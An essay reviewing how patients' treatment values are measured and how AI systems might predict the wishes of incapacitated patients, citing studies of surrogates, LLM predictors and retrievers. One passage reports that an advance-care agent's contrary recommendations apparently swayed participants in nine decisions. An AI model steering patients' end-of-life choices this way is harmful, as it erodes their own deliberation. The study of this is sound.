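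The two methods disagree, as ways of measuring such values often do. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used both with 99 Dutch business students and excluded two who would not trade away any years of life. For three states of imperfect health, the standard gamble gave average values of 0.75, 0.71 and 0.52, and the time trade-off gave 0.67, 0.61 and 0.39. If the middle state were life without a voice, the gamble would favour surgery in the invented case and the time trade-off would favour radiation.

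Lipman and colleagues explain much of the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A person who takes life without a voice as the starting point sees death as a loss and the restored voice as a gain, so she demands better odds before she gambles. Her answer then overstates how good she finds that life. If losses weigh λ times as much as gains, and she reads the probabilities correctly, the corrected value is

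*q* = *p* / (*p* + λ × (1 − *p*))

The median student had a λ of 2. At that value, an answer of 0.80 becomes 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.40), or 0.67, and a clear case for surgery becomes a tie. Loss aversion also raises answers to the time trade-off, because giving up years is a loss too. People also tend to underrate high probabilities, but this affects only answers to the gamble.

After correcting for all of this person by person, Lipman and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods. But the corrected values were very low. The value of the mildest health state fell to about 0.5, while the official Dutch figure is 0.876, so two methods can agree and both be wrong. It is also unclear whether a doctor should correct for loss aversion, since a patient's dread of losing something may be part of what she values.

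### Inferring values from choices

Few people know what odds they would accept when their life is at risk. In a discrete choice experiment, they do something easier: they choose between two treatments, several times, and a statistical model estimates from their choices the trade-offs they would accept. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 333 visitors to a Dutch fair for people over 50.

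The researchers chose five features that might matter in a life-threatening illness: years of life, independence, pain, memory problems and the cost to society. Each feature had three levels. For years of life, these were six months, two years and five years. That makes 243 possible treatments, too many to compare, so software selected 18 informative pairs and each participant saw six of them. Participants had to pick one treatment from each pair even if they liked neither.

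The model assumes that each treatment has a total value *V*, the sum of a weight for each of its features, and that a random element also affects the choice. The chance of choosing treatment A over treatment B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

and the computer finds the weights that best fit the answers. Two years of life instead of six months had a weight of +0.46, and living in a nursing home instead of independently had −1.19. A treatment that offers two years in a nursing home therefore scores 0.73 below one that offers six months of independence, if everything else is equal. The formula gives it a 32% chance of being the one a participant picks.

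Some of the weights are hard to believe. Five years of life had a weight of only 0.17, which was too small to distinguish from zero and lower than the weight for two years, although hardly anyone would prefer two years to five. The averages also describe few of the participants. A further analysis found that about 22% put length of life first, while about 78% cared more about independence and low costs to society. Age, sex and education did not explain the differences that Hanewinkel and colleagues tested for, so a doctor could not have guessed a person's priorities from those facts.

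*Impact of patient sex on selection for abdominal aortic aneurysm repair* notes that the method relies on people choosing rationally, with any departures due to chance. In its usual form, the method also assumes that enough of one benefit can make up for the lack of another, which is false for a patient who would refuse a feeding tube whatever the benefits. Researchers can catch some problems with extra questions. *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* repeated one choice to check whether preferences were stable. That would expose careless answers, but not a bias that the format produces in the same direction each time.

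### What one choice reveals

A system that has a rough estimate of the patient's values can improve it using a single choice. In the throat-cancer case, suppose the system assigns equal probability to three values of *q*, and the patient then says she would choose radiation. The numbers are again invented.

| Value of life without a voice (*q*) | Probability before her choice | Chance that such a person picks radiation | Probability after she picks radiation |
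|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 73% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 45% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 20% | 14% |

The third column allows for mistakes. Someone with a *q* of 0.9 should choose surgery but might misread the question, and someone at 0.7 is so near the threshold that they are almost equally likely to choose either treatment. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *q* is 0.5 becomes 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.45 + 0.20), or 53%. The average estimate of *q* falls from 0.70 to 0.62, below the threshold, so the system would now lean towards radiation.

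The result also depends on the starting assumption. Suppose the system starts with a 20% chance that a patient's *q* is below the threshold, because most earlier patients preferred surgery, and that people choose in line with their values 90% of the time. If this patient picks radiation, the chance that it suits her rises to 69%. A second, independent choice of radiation would raise it to 95%. A patient with an uncommon preference therefore has to express it more often than others before the estimate reflects it.

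### The volunteers and the patients

The 20% is close to what *Speech and survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981) found among healthy firefighters and executives. The real odds at the time were also similar to the invented ones. About 60% of patients with this stage of cancer were alive three years after surgery, compared with 30% to 40% after radiation. Counting only survival to three years, surgery is better when *q* exceeds 0.50 if 30% survive after radiation, or 0.67 if 40% do.

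In a letter also titled *Speech and Survival*, Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982) objected that none of the volunteers had the disease, and that the anxiety or depression that comes with it would affect the decision. Later work with patients partly answers this objection. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997) questioned 46 people whose larynx had been removed, and 20% would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. The match with McNeil's figure is probably a coincidence, since the questions differed and the study could include only people who had chosen surgery and survived. Six of only 13 health care providers (46%) thought their patients would make that trade.

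The patients' priorities also suggest that the question about the voice is incomplete. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked 151 treated patients to imagine a new diagnosis and make 15 choices between treatments that differed in seven features. They estimated each patient's weights separately, using the whole group's answers to make the estimates more stable. A feature's importance was the change in a patient's utility between its best and worst levels, as a share of the total for all seven. Swallowing ranked first (25.7%) and lifespan second (21.5%). The voice ranked fifth (9.2%), although healthy people in an earlier study by the same research group had ranked it second.

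Upton and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies' scores directly. The scores also depend on which levels of each outcome were offered. In the worst voice outcome, patients could still speak with rehabilitation, whereas the worst swallowing outcome was complete reliance on a feeding tube. Even so, most people can foresee that treating voice box cancer may affect their speech, and fewer expect trouble with eating.

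Radiation can also damage swallowing, especially in combination with chemotherapy. If life after radiation is worth only 0.8 to the patient in the invented case, radiation's score drops from 0.40 to 0.32, and the threshold for surgery drops from 0.67 to 0.53. An interviewer who measured *q* perfectly but never asked about swallowing could recommend the wrong treatment.

### Past choices and written statements

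A patient could also tell an AI system what matters to her. Economists call this a stated preference, and they call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference. Discrete choice experiments fall between the two, because people choose between hypothetical options.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two kinds of evidence using lotteries for money. 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made their own choices from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, an LLM made by Anthropic, correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person.

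Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, if they came from the harder questions rather than ones nearly everyone answers the same way. The LLM had no advantage over older methods. An ordinary expected-utility model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75%.

The problem with the instructions seems to be how people wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not tell which worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance.

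When the models had both kinds of evidence and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. By buying one model instead of the other, a hospital would be deciding, perhaps unknowingly, how much weight to give a patient's own words relative to her record. Under the rule that Di Palma and colleagues propose, what she says now would always take priority.

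Past choices are a better guide in the experiment than they would be in medicine, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A patient deciding about throat surgery has probably never made a similar choice, and she may have based her earlier medical decisions on cost or a doctor's instructions. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that people may leave off a seatbelt while believing that life is priceless, so behaviour is not automatically a better guide than words.

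Data from Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest a limit on how accurately anything can predict people's choices. They showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life each person would prefer for themselves. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same life only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answer at random in about 30% of cases. If so, even a system with complete information about everyone's true preferences would correctly predict about 85% of their choices.

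### Telling one patient from another

The tests closest to medicine use synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 of them from the answers of people with a history of cancer to a discrete choice experiment. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, was given 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. In a separate test with fewer examples, its accuracy was 53% after five choices, barely better than chance, and 64% after ten, after which more examples helped little.

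Cheng and colleagues compare this accuracy with that of surrogates, who decide for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. A higher standard applies when a patient can speak for herself, because the system could ask her.

An average of 70% may also reflect preferences that nearly all patients share. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), by the same researchers, therefore tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic kidney patients who each weighed their options differently. The patients chose between donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how long the wait would be. GPT-4 predicted a further choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five. Seeing more of a patient's choices seems to help, but the margins of error for one and five choices overlap. GPT-4 reached most of its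 accuracy after a single choice, and some of that accuracy could come from almost everyone wanting a kidney that lasts.

Abdel Haq and colleagues found no such benefit from background information. GPT-5.4 picked the life story that most Americans prefer in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs. Giving it a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then adding answers to eight questions about attitudes to topics such as risk and longevity, did not meaningfully improve the results. The details a hospital already has on file may therefore be of little help in predicting what a patient wants. Without information about her choices, a model is likely to fall back on the average person's values or its own defaults.

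### Preferences formed while answering

The researchers assigned fixed preferences to the synthetic kidney patients. A real patient may have no settled view of life without a voice until somebody asks her. She then forms one from whatever comes to mind, such as the first number the interviewer mentioned or a memory of an uncle who used an electronic voice. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. If *q* is formed this way, the standard gamble has partly created the value it was supposed to measure, and multiplying *q* by accurate survival figures makes the result look more precise than it is.

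The students in Lipman and colleagues' experiment behaved somewhat like this. Twenty-nine of the 97 gave at least one state of health a lower value than another state that was worse in some respects and better in none. The gamble also gave higher values than the time trade-off for every state. Carelessness could explain the inconsistent rankings, but carelessness alone would scatter the answers in all directions instead of making the gamble's values consistently higher.

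Other evidence suggests that patients do have some stable values. The gap between the methods disappeared once the researchers corrected for loss aversion and the other distortions, as one would expect if both methods were imperfect measures of the same underlying value. Ellis and Huang could also predict people's later choices better from their earlier ones than from no information, so some preferences seem to persist between choices. The most plausible reading is that many patients know their broad priorities but not the exact rate at which they would trade one for another. This matters much more for a patient near 0.67 than for one who would accept almost anything to stay alive. When a patient is near 0.67, a doctor might do better to ask her in two different ways and tell her if the answers disagree.

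Tests of AI systems can easily miss this problem. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured whether four small LLMs could discover users' hidden preferences by asking questions, on topics that included medical care. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task. But the users were also LLMs, each given a fixed list of preferences to reveal, so the right answers were set before the questioning began.

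### Changing one's mind about resuscitation

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) observed people working out what they wanted. They built ACPAgent, a prototype for advance care planning, and 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained it to speak for them if they ever lost the capacity to decide. Participants first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and how much cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family in conflict, and said each time whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). After each answer, the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave its own recommendation and reasons, and participants could change their settings before the next scenario.

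Nine of the 15 revised at least one preference. The activities they valued stayed mostly the same, while their goals of care and tolerance for pain and cost changed more. One woman lowered both tolerances from 5 to 1 after a scenario about years of dependency and a move to a nursing home, and explained that CPR would be burdensome.

This could well be reflection. Participants said that details of the scenario had influenced 57 of their 75 decisions, and one said that without a description of the suffering involved she would just say yes to CPR, assuming she would return to normal. Someone who changes her answer after learning what the outcome might be like has a better-informed preference than before. On Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative model, conversations should sometimes change people's values.

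The agent may also have influenced participants. In nine of the 75 decisions (a different nine from the nine people above), it recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then agreed with it. The 87% agreement rate that Sim and colleagues report includes those nine decisions. Before seeing the agent's advice, participants had made the same choice as the agent in 56 of the 75 decisions, or 75%.

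One woman said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", which might mean that it had expressed her view or supplied one. Another felt that the bot was training her and not the other way round. A third participant, by contrast, complained that it was too agreeable to make him think. Participants also changed their settings to steer the agent towards a better recommendation next time, so some of the revisions may have come from neither reflection nor the agent's influence.

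The study cannot separate these explanations, because everyone saw both the scenarios and the agent's advice. A comparison group that saw only the scenarios would show how many people change their minds without advice. Another group whose agent argued the opposite side would show how many people follow the advice whichever side the agent takes. Asking everyone again a month later, without the agent, would show which changes last.

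As one useful safeguard, the prototype had people commit themselves before they saw the recommendation. But its agent used only the answers from the latest round. If it had kept the earlier answers and the reasons for them, a patient or her doctor could see when she changed her mind and what she had just read.

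## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot decide

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) opens with a 26-year-old woman who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. Doctors save her life, but lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She never wrote an advance directive, and her family cannot agree on what she would choose. Asking her to consider a gamble or make a series of choices could have revealed her values while she could speak, but now other people have to infer them.

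The usual rule for deciding on behalf of a patient who cannot is substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into two parts. One is the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she had the capacity. The other is the moral claim that the right choice is whatever matches the answer. In many countries, a surrogate who follows this rule may not simply apply the best-interests standard, which favours the option that most promotes the patient's overall well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that the patient's preferences matter under both standards, since it is hard to say what is good for someone without knowing what she cares about.

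### How well surrogates predict

Because an unconscious patient cannot confirm a surrogate's answer, researchers test surrogates using hypothetical illnesses. They ask people who are still competent which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time.

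Surrogates' accuracy varies widely with the question. In the studies of cognitive impairment collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71%, but in one 1997 study of 60 pairs it ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. Talking beforehand seems to help. In the 1997 study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. A 1994 study of 50 pairs found that surrogates were 29% more accurate on average when the pair had already discussed the patient's preferences. It also found a larger difference, 34%, for not going to church, which is a reason to be cautious about results from so small a sample.

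Surrogates' 68% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is clearly better than chance, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no more reliable than chance. But chance is a low standard. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023), 92.2% of 1,430 Swiss adults aged 58 and over said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were very unlikely to regain mental capacity. A stranger who always guessed "no treatment" would be right about 92% of them, and a husband who was right 80% of the time would do worse. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how often the majority answer is correct.

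Surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, also seem to contribute to their recommendations on life-sustaining treatment, according to an October 2026 finding reported in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*. Some people also think a surrogate should override a patient's known wishes. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) summarises a survey about a hypothetical elderly patient with a physical impairment. When the patient's wishes were unknown, 72% of respondents said the surrogate should choose life-extending care. That rose to 92% when the patient wanted such care and fell to 23% when the patient preferred comfort care.

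### Three designs

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would compare a patient's characteristics, such as age and sex, with a large survey of what treatment people would want in various conditions. It would then estimate what people like the patient would choose. It would use patterns like those Vilpert and colleagues found in the Swiss data. Among otherwise similar people, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to want resuscitation, people over 75 were 20 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64, and people without a partner were 8 points less likely than those with one. If these effects simply add up, a 78-year-old woman living alone is about 40 points less likely to want resuscitation than a 60-year-old man with a partner who resembles her in other respects. But every woman who fits that description would get the same prediction,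 including those who want every possible treatment.

The personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, is meant to avoid this. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM that learns from material by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and interviews. Developers would fine-tune an existing LLM, training it further on this material until its output reflected the patient's patterns. A clinician would then describe the medical situation, and the model would write what the patient would probably have preferred. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and clinicians to treat the answer as one piece of evidence. As of April 2026 they had not finished and tested a detailed prototype. A related project at the National University of Singapore relies less on old correspondence.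 According to NUS's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system learns from structured scenarios how someone's priorities, such as living long or staying independent, shift from one situation to another.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes searching the same personal material without making a prediction from it. Her patient preference retriever uses vector search. Software converts each passage and the clinician's question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, then selects the passages closest to the question. The family sees the patient's own sentences, sorted into those for and against treatment, each with its date, setting and a link to the original. The family and clinicians decide what the sentences mean.

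| Design | Input | Processing | Output | If the patient left nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based predictor | The patient's characteristics and a survey of other people | Statistical correlation | The likely choice of similar people | Predicts as usual, since it never relied on her statements |
| Personalised predictor (P4) | Text by or about the patient | Fine-tuned LLM | A predicted preference for this patient | May fall back on general patterns without showing it |
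| Retriever | Text by the patient | Vector search | Her own statements for and against, with date and source | May return nothing, or unrelated passages |

### Seventy per cent on resuscitation

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) presents the first working predictor based on machine learning. Its three models use answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model uses only demographic data, another uses information that hospitals are likely to have in electronic records, and the third adds richer information about the person's preferences. To test the models on people outside their training data, the researchers split the participants into five groups and tested on each group after training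 on the other four.

The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models, even the one given only demographic facts, predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. None of the three was a P4 in the original sense, since they were trained on survey answers and did not involve an LLM fine-tuned on a person's writing.

Always predicting the most common answer gives a baseline for judging the models' 70.6% accuracy. In the sample that Vilpert and colleagues drew from the same survey, 58.6% wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would have been right that often. Meier and colleagues put the share at 65.2% after weighting the answers to represent the wider population. The models therefore beat always guessing "yes" by about 12 percentage points on the first figure and 5 on the second. The samples may not match exactly,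 but if Starke and colleagues counted each participant once, the unweighted 58.6% is the fairer comparison. A gain of 12 points is useful, but the models still wrongly predict whether about 29 people in 100 want to be resuscitated.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes a race towards ever more complex models, driven by the assumption that more data will help them predict what patients want more accurately. Extra data about a patient can help most where people are divided, as they are over resuscitation. It would help far less on the question about permanent incapacity, where 92.2% of people already agree.

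The survey answers are also an imperfect target for prediction because the question did not say how ill the person would be. Vilpert and colleagues suspect that many respondents pictured themselves in their present, fairly good health. Most respondents also did not know how rarely resuscitation outside hospital succeeds, so a model that predicts their answers accurately will reproduce this misunderstanding.

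This matters for the P4 because its proposers, Earp and colleagues, want it to predict the choice most consistent with a patient's values, even if she would actually choose differently. They said so in reply to the philosopher Schwan, and gave the example of a patient who had always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. In their view, a good predictor should not repeat that refusal. But a test that scores predictions against people's stated choices would count such a predictor as wrong. To score it correctly, researchers would have to inform participants properly and give them time to think before recording the answers used in the test.

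### What surrogates do with a prediction

A predictor that advises a surrogate helps only if it makes the surrogate's final answer more accurate. In an August 2026 study that trained its model on dilemmas, surrogates predicted correctly 55.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% of the time when they saw the model's output, which is about one more correct prediction in every 15.

The gain could be small because the model was weak or because people ignored it, and simple arithmetic helps to separate the two. Suppose surrogates keep their answer when the model agrees with them and switch to its answer in a fixed share *f* of disagreements, whether or not the model happens to be right. Then

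gain in accuracy = *f* × (model's accuracy − surrogates' accuracy)

If a model were right 62% of the time, a gain of 6.7 percentage points would mean that surrogates accepted its prediction in about 96% of disagreements, so a larger gain would require a better model. If it were right 70% of the time, they would have accepted its prediction in about 45% of disagreements, and if it were right 80% of the time, in only 27%. In that last case, surrogates would need a reason to trust the model they already had.

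Surrogates can have good reasons for refusing to accept a model's prediction. A husband who remembers what his wife said at her father's deathbed has information that the model may lack. But a husband who merely assumes that his wife shares his views may feel just as sure. An old message from his wife might help either husband check his belief, but a prediction without supporting evidence does not.

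Some surrogates also reject the question of what the patient would want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, while the other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. These attitudes would matter more in an actual decision than in a guessing task. A mother, for example, could accept that her daughter would have refused a feeding tube and still be unable to agree to its removal.

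Others fear that people will follow the prediction too readily. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* describes a hypothetical family who are convinced that treatment no longer fits who their mother was, but whose view conflicts with the AI's prediction. Since courts have ranked substituted judgement above best interests, the clinical team might feel bound to follow the prediction. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use the P4, unless the patient was known to want it, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They also suggest that a conflicting prediction could lead relatives to notice when their own grief or finances are influencing them, though they concede that it could add to the strain. Families and clinicians could still give the prediction more weight than it deserves. Hospitals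 could reduce this risk by having the family write down their own view and reasons before they see the output.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani thinks the P4 fails even if everyone uses it sensibly. If a patient's digital footprint contains evidence of what she would want, people would do better to read that evidence directly, which makes the P4 unnecessary. If it contains no such evidence, the P4 will still produce a fluent answer based on patterns from its general training, and nobody will be able to tell that the answer has little to do with the patient.

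Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message is more convincing evidence, and it shows that she said this recently, to someone she trusted, during a serious conversation. In another version, she never wrote anything relevant, and the P4 predicts with equal confidence that she would want to live.

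The third version is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers withdrawing life support from paralysed people a sin, and she often said the same. Lately she has confided doubts to a friend while repeating the old view to her family, for fear of their judgement. Fine-tuning favours whatever occurs most often in the text, so the P4 would probably answer with the view she was abandoning. Giving recent or private messages more weight would not solve this, because both sets of messages are recent and private. The retriever would show the family both sets side by side, so they could see the conflict.

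Earp and colleagues regard the model's tendency to fall back on its general training as a technical problem. Developers can change how many of its layers they update and how many times it trains on the patient's data, and experiments will show how well that works. They also argue that a P4 could give reasons that people can evaluate, for example by citing an email from 1990 in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition. This reply gives Marchegiani much of what she wants. An email is good evidence if it exists, but LLMs sometimes invent quotations, and she points out that no current method can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message. The family would have to look up the email before trusting the reason, and the retriever is meant to let them do that.

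The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is spread across many small clues. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, no single choice revealed a person's attitude to risk, yet 13 choices together predicted later ones fairly well. Similarly, hundreds of remarks in a patient's letters about driving, living alone and hating to ask for help could reveal how much she valued independence, even if none of them mentioned a ventilator. A retriever might miss these remarks, or return so many that the family would have to combine them unaided, which people do badly. Marchegiani could answer that an inference from scattered remarks is too uncertain for a decision about life support, but a trial could settle whether it is.

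The retriever also does more interpretation than it seems to. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence that she might accept it. But many organ donors want every chance of recovery, and a religious person may be at peace with dying. Sorting statements into "for" and "against" already requires predicting what they imply. Listing them by date, without the two headings, would leave that judgement to the people who knew her. The retriever can also intrude further on a patient's privacy, by showing the family an affair or a sexual orientation that a P4's prediction would only have suggested.

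How accurate a P4 would be is still largely a guess. Its defenders rely partly on a study in which LLM agents imitated 1,052 people after two-hour interviews. Marchegiani objects that those agents had access to the interview transcript when they answered, while a fine-tuned P4 would not. The agents' score of about 85% was also relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues report this elsewhere in their paper, but both sides treat the score as plain accuracy. In the life-story experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues, people repeated their choices 74% of the time, and 85% of that is 63%. The tasks differ, so 63% does not predict the P4's accuracy, but it would be a mistake to compare the 85% directly with surrogates' 68%.

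### Right for the wrong reasons

Even an accurate P4 would need a justification. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) asks what that could be, beyond relieving surrogates' distress. The P4's proposers answer that using it respects the autonomy the patient used to have. Many critics doubt that a correct prediction is enough to respect that autonomy.

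Marchegiani gives a deliberately absurd example in which people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. A model predicts that a patient who did both would refuse, and the prediction happens to be right. The outcome matches her wishes, but her values played no part in reaching it. Starke and Jox, two of the researchers who later built the Swiss predictor, argued that respect for autonomy requires someone to understand and apply the patient's reasoning, which takes the kind of knowledge that comes from a relationship with her.

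Earp and colleagues reply with the example of a grandfather who does not want treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect him by following this limit even if they have no idea why he chose it. Earp and colleagues add that if relatives' deeper understanding were as useful as critics suppose, relatives would predict patients' wishes better than they do.

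The grandfather example shows that others can respect a wish without understanding it, but it does not fully answer the objection, because his family knows what he wants, presumably from him. A prediction based on a taste for horror films rests only on a correlation. Someone who knows that a patient refused a ventilator because she dreaded dependence can work out what she would say about three days on one after routine surgery. There is no reason to expect a model that relied on her taste in films to get this new case right. Knowing a patient's reasons therefore matters for accuracy as well as respect, at least when the situation is unlike those the model has learned from.

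Annoni goes further and holds that even a prediction based on the patient's real values would not respect her autonomy, because that requires following a preference she expressed through some specific act of self-determination. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reconstruction of what someone would probably want from a preference that she formed deliberately and authorised others to use. Earp and colleagues respond that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour and so stays connected to her values. Marchegiani claims only that the retriever may sometimes find a real decision, such as a long exchange of messages in which a patient concludes that she wants to donate her organs, and that it is otherwise no worse than the P4.

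A treatment that fits the values a patient held can be autonomous in only one of Miller's four senses, authenticity. It cannot be her free action, and she has neither deliberated about it nor reflected on the values behind it. Annoni is right that prediction cannot supply the other three, but neither can a husband's guess, so the objection counts against the P4 no more than against an ordinary surrogate. The exception is a surrogate the patient appointed, because appointing someone to decide is itself an act of self-determination. A patient could authorise a predictor in the same way, and following its output would then respect a decision she had made. If she had never heard of the P4, its output would only be evidence of what she would have wanted.

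A prediction might still be useful evidence. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to improve best-interests decisions instead. That would avoid presenting a prediction as the patient's own decision, and it might also be acceptable to the five surrogates who rejected predictors because they base their decisions on the patient's best interests.

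### When preferences change

All three designs rely on information recorded earlier, from the patient or from other people, but preferences can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life wishes, which found that most patients' preferences stayed stable but roughly 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If each change reversed a yes-or-no answer, a perfect record of patients' earlier wishes would match their later ones only about 70% of the time.

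Substituted judgement avoids part of the difficulty because it relies on the preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous. Changes before then still matter, such as Alice's loss of faith. Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 could include data from the past few weeks, whereas an advance directive may be years old and her family may not have seen her recently. Newer data would help only if the model gave it enough weight against decades of older messages.

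It is less clear how to handle later changes in preference. A patient who once wrote that she would rather die than need constant care might appear content once she has severe dementia. Following her old preference respects the person she was when she wrote it, but may go against her interests now. Earp and colleagues say that clinicians should ask about her current attitudes as far as she can express them, because these may be clues to her earlier preferences and may also deserve consideration in their own right. More accurate predictions cannot show whether her earlier preferences or her current attitudes should prevail when they conflict.

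Asking patients who regain capacity cannot settle whether a prediction was right, because the illness may have changed them and their answers may differ from what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people who are close to losing capacity what they want, asking them again if they recover, and comparing both answers with predictions based only on data from before the loss. Predictions that matched both answers would have better support than predictions that matched a healthy person's answer to a questionnaire, but such a study would be slow and hard to run.

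Mertes asks why anyone should try to predict patients' wishes when people could simply write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for directives have had little success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Vilpert and colleagues are more positive, noting that planning often improves communication and brings patients and their carers closer to agreement, which should help relatives who later have to guess what the patient would want.

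The two approaches could also work together. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 fill in a draft directive while the person can still correct it. This avoids Annoni's objection, because she would approve the preferences herself, and her corrections would show where the model goes wrong. But she might approve whatever it has written, much as some people in the study by Sim and colleagues came to agree with an agent that had just contradicted them. It would be safer to ask for her own answers before showing her the draft.

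## Telling a reasoning error from an unusual preference

When a patient who can speak for herself makes a choice that puzzles her doctor, the doctor has to decide whether to explain again or accept her answer. Suppose two patients, Ruth and Nora, face the invented throat-cancer choice, in which surgery offers a 60% chance of survival without a voice and radiation offers a 40% chance of survival with one. Both refuse surgery. Ruth values life without a voice at 0.8 but wrongly believes that surgery gives her only a 45% chance of survival. Nora knows the correct figure and values life without a voice at 0.6.

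Ruth: 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36

Nora: 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36

Surgery is worth 0.36 to both Ruth and Nora, and radiation is worth 0.40, so they make the same choice. Once they have correct information, the value of surgery to Ruth rises to 0.48 and she changes her mind, while Nora learns nothing new and still prefers radiation. If the doctor accepts both refusals, Ruth gets a treatment she would have rejected had she known the facts, but if the doctor keeps arguing with both, Nora has to defend a choice that was already right for her.

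A system that sees only their choices could also misjudge what Ruth wants. If it assumes everyone knows the real survival figure, it will infer that both women value life without a voice at less than 0.67, which is false for Ruth. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' values from their routes, describes the same problem: when a model leaves out something that affects a choice, the inferred values can also reflect the person's beliefs and constraints.

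### Doing one's best with a poor memory

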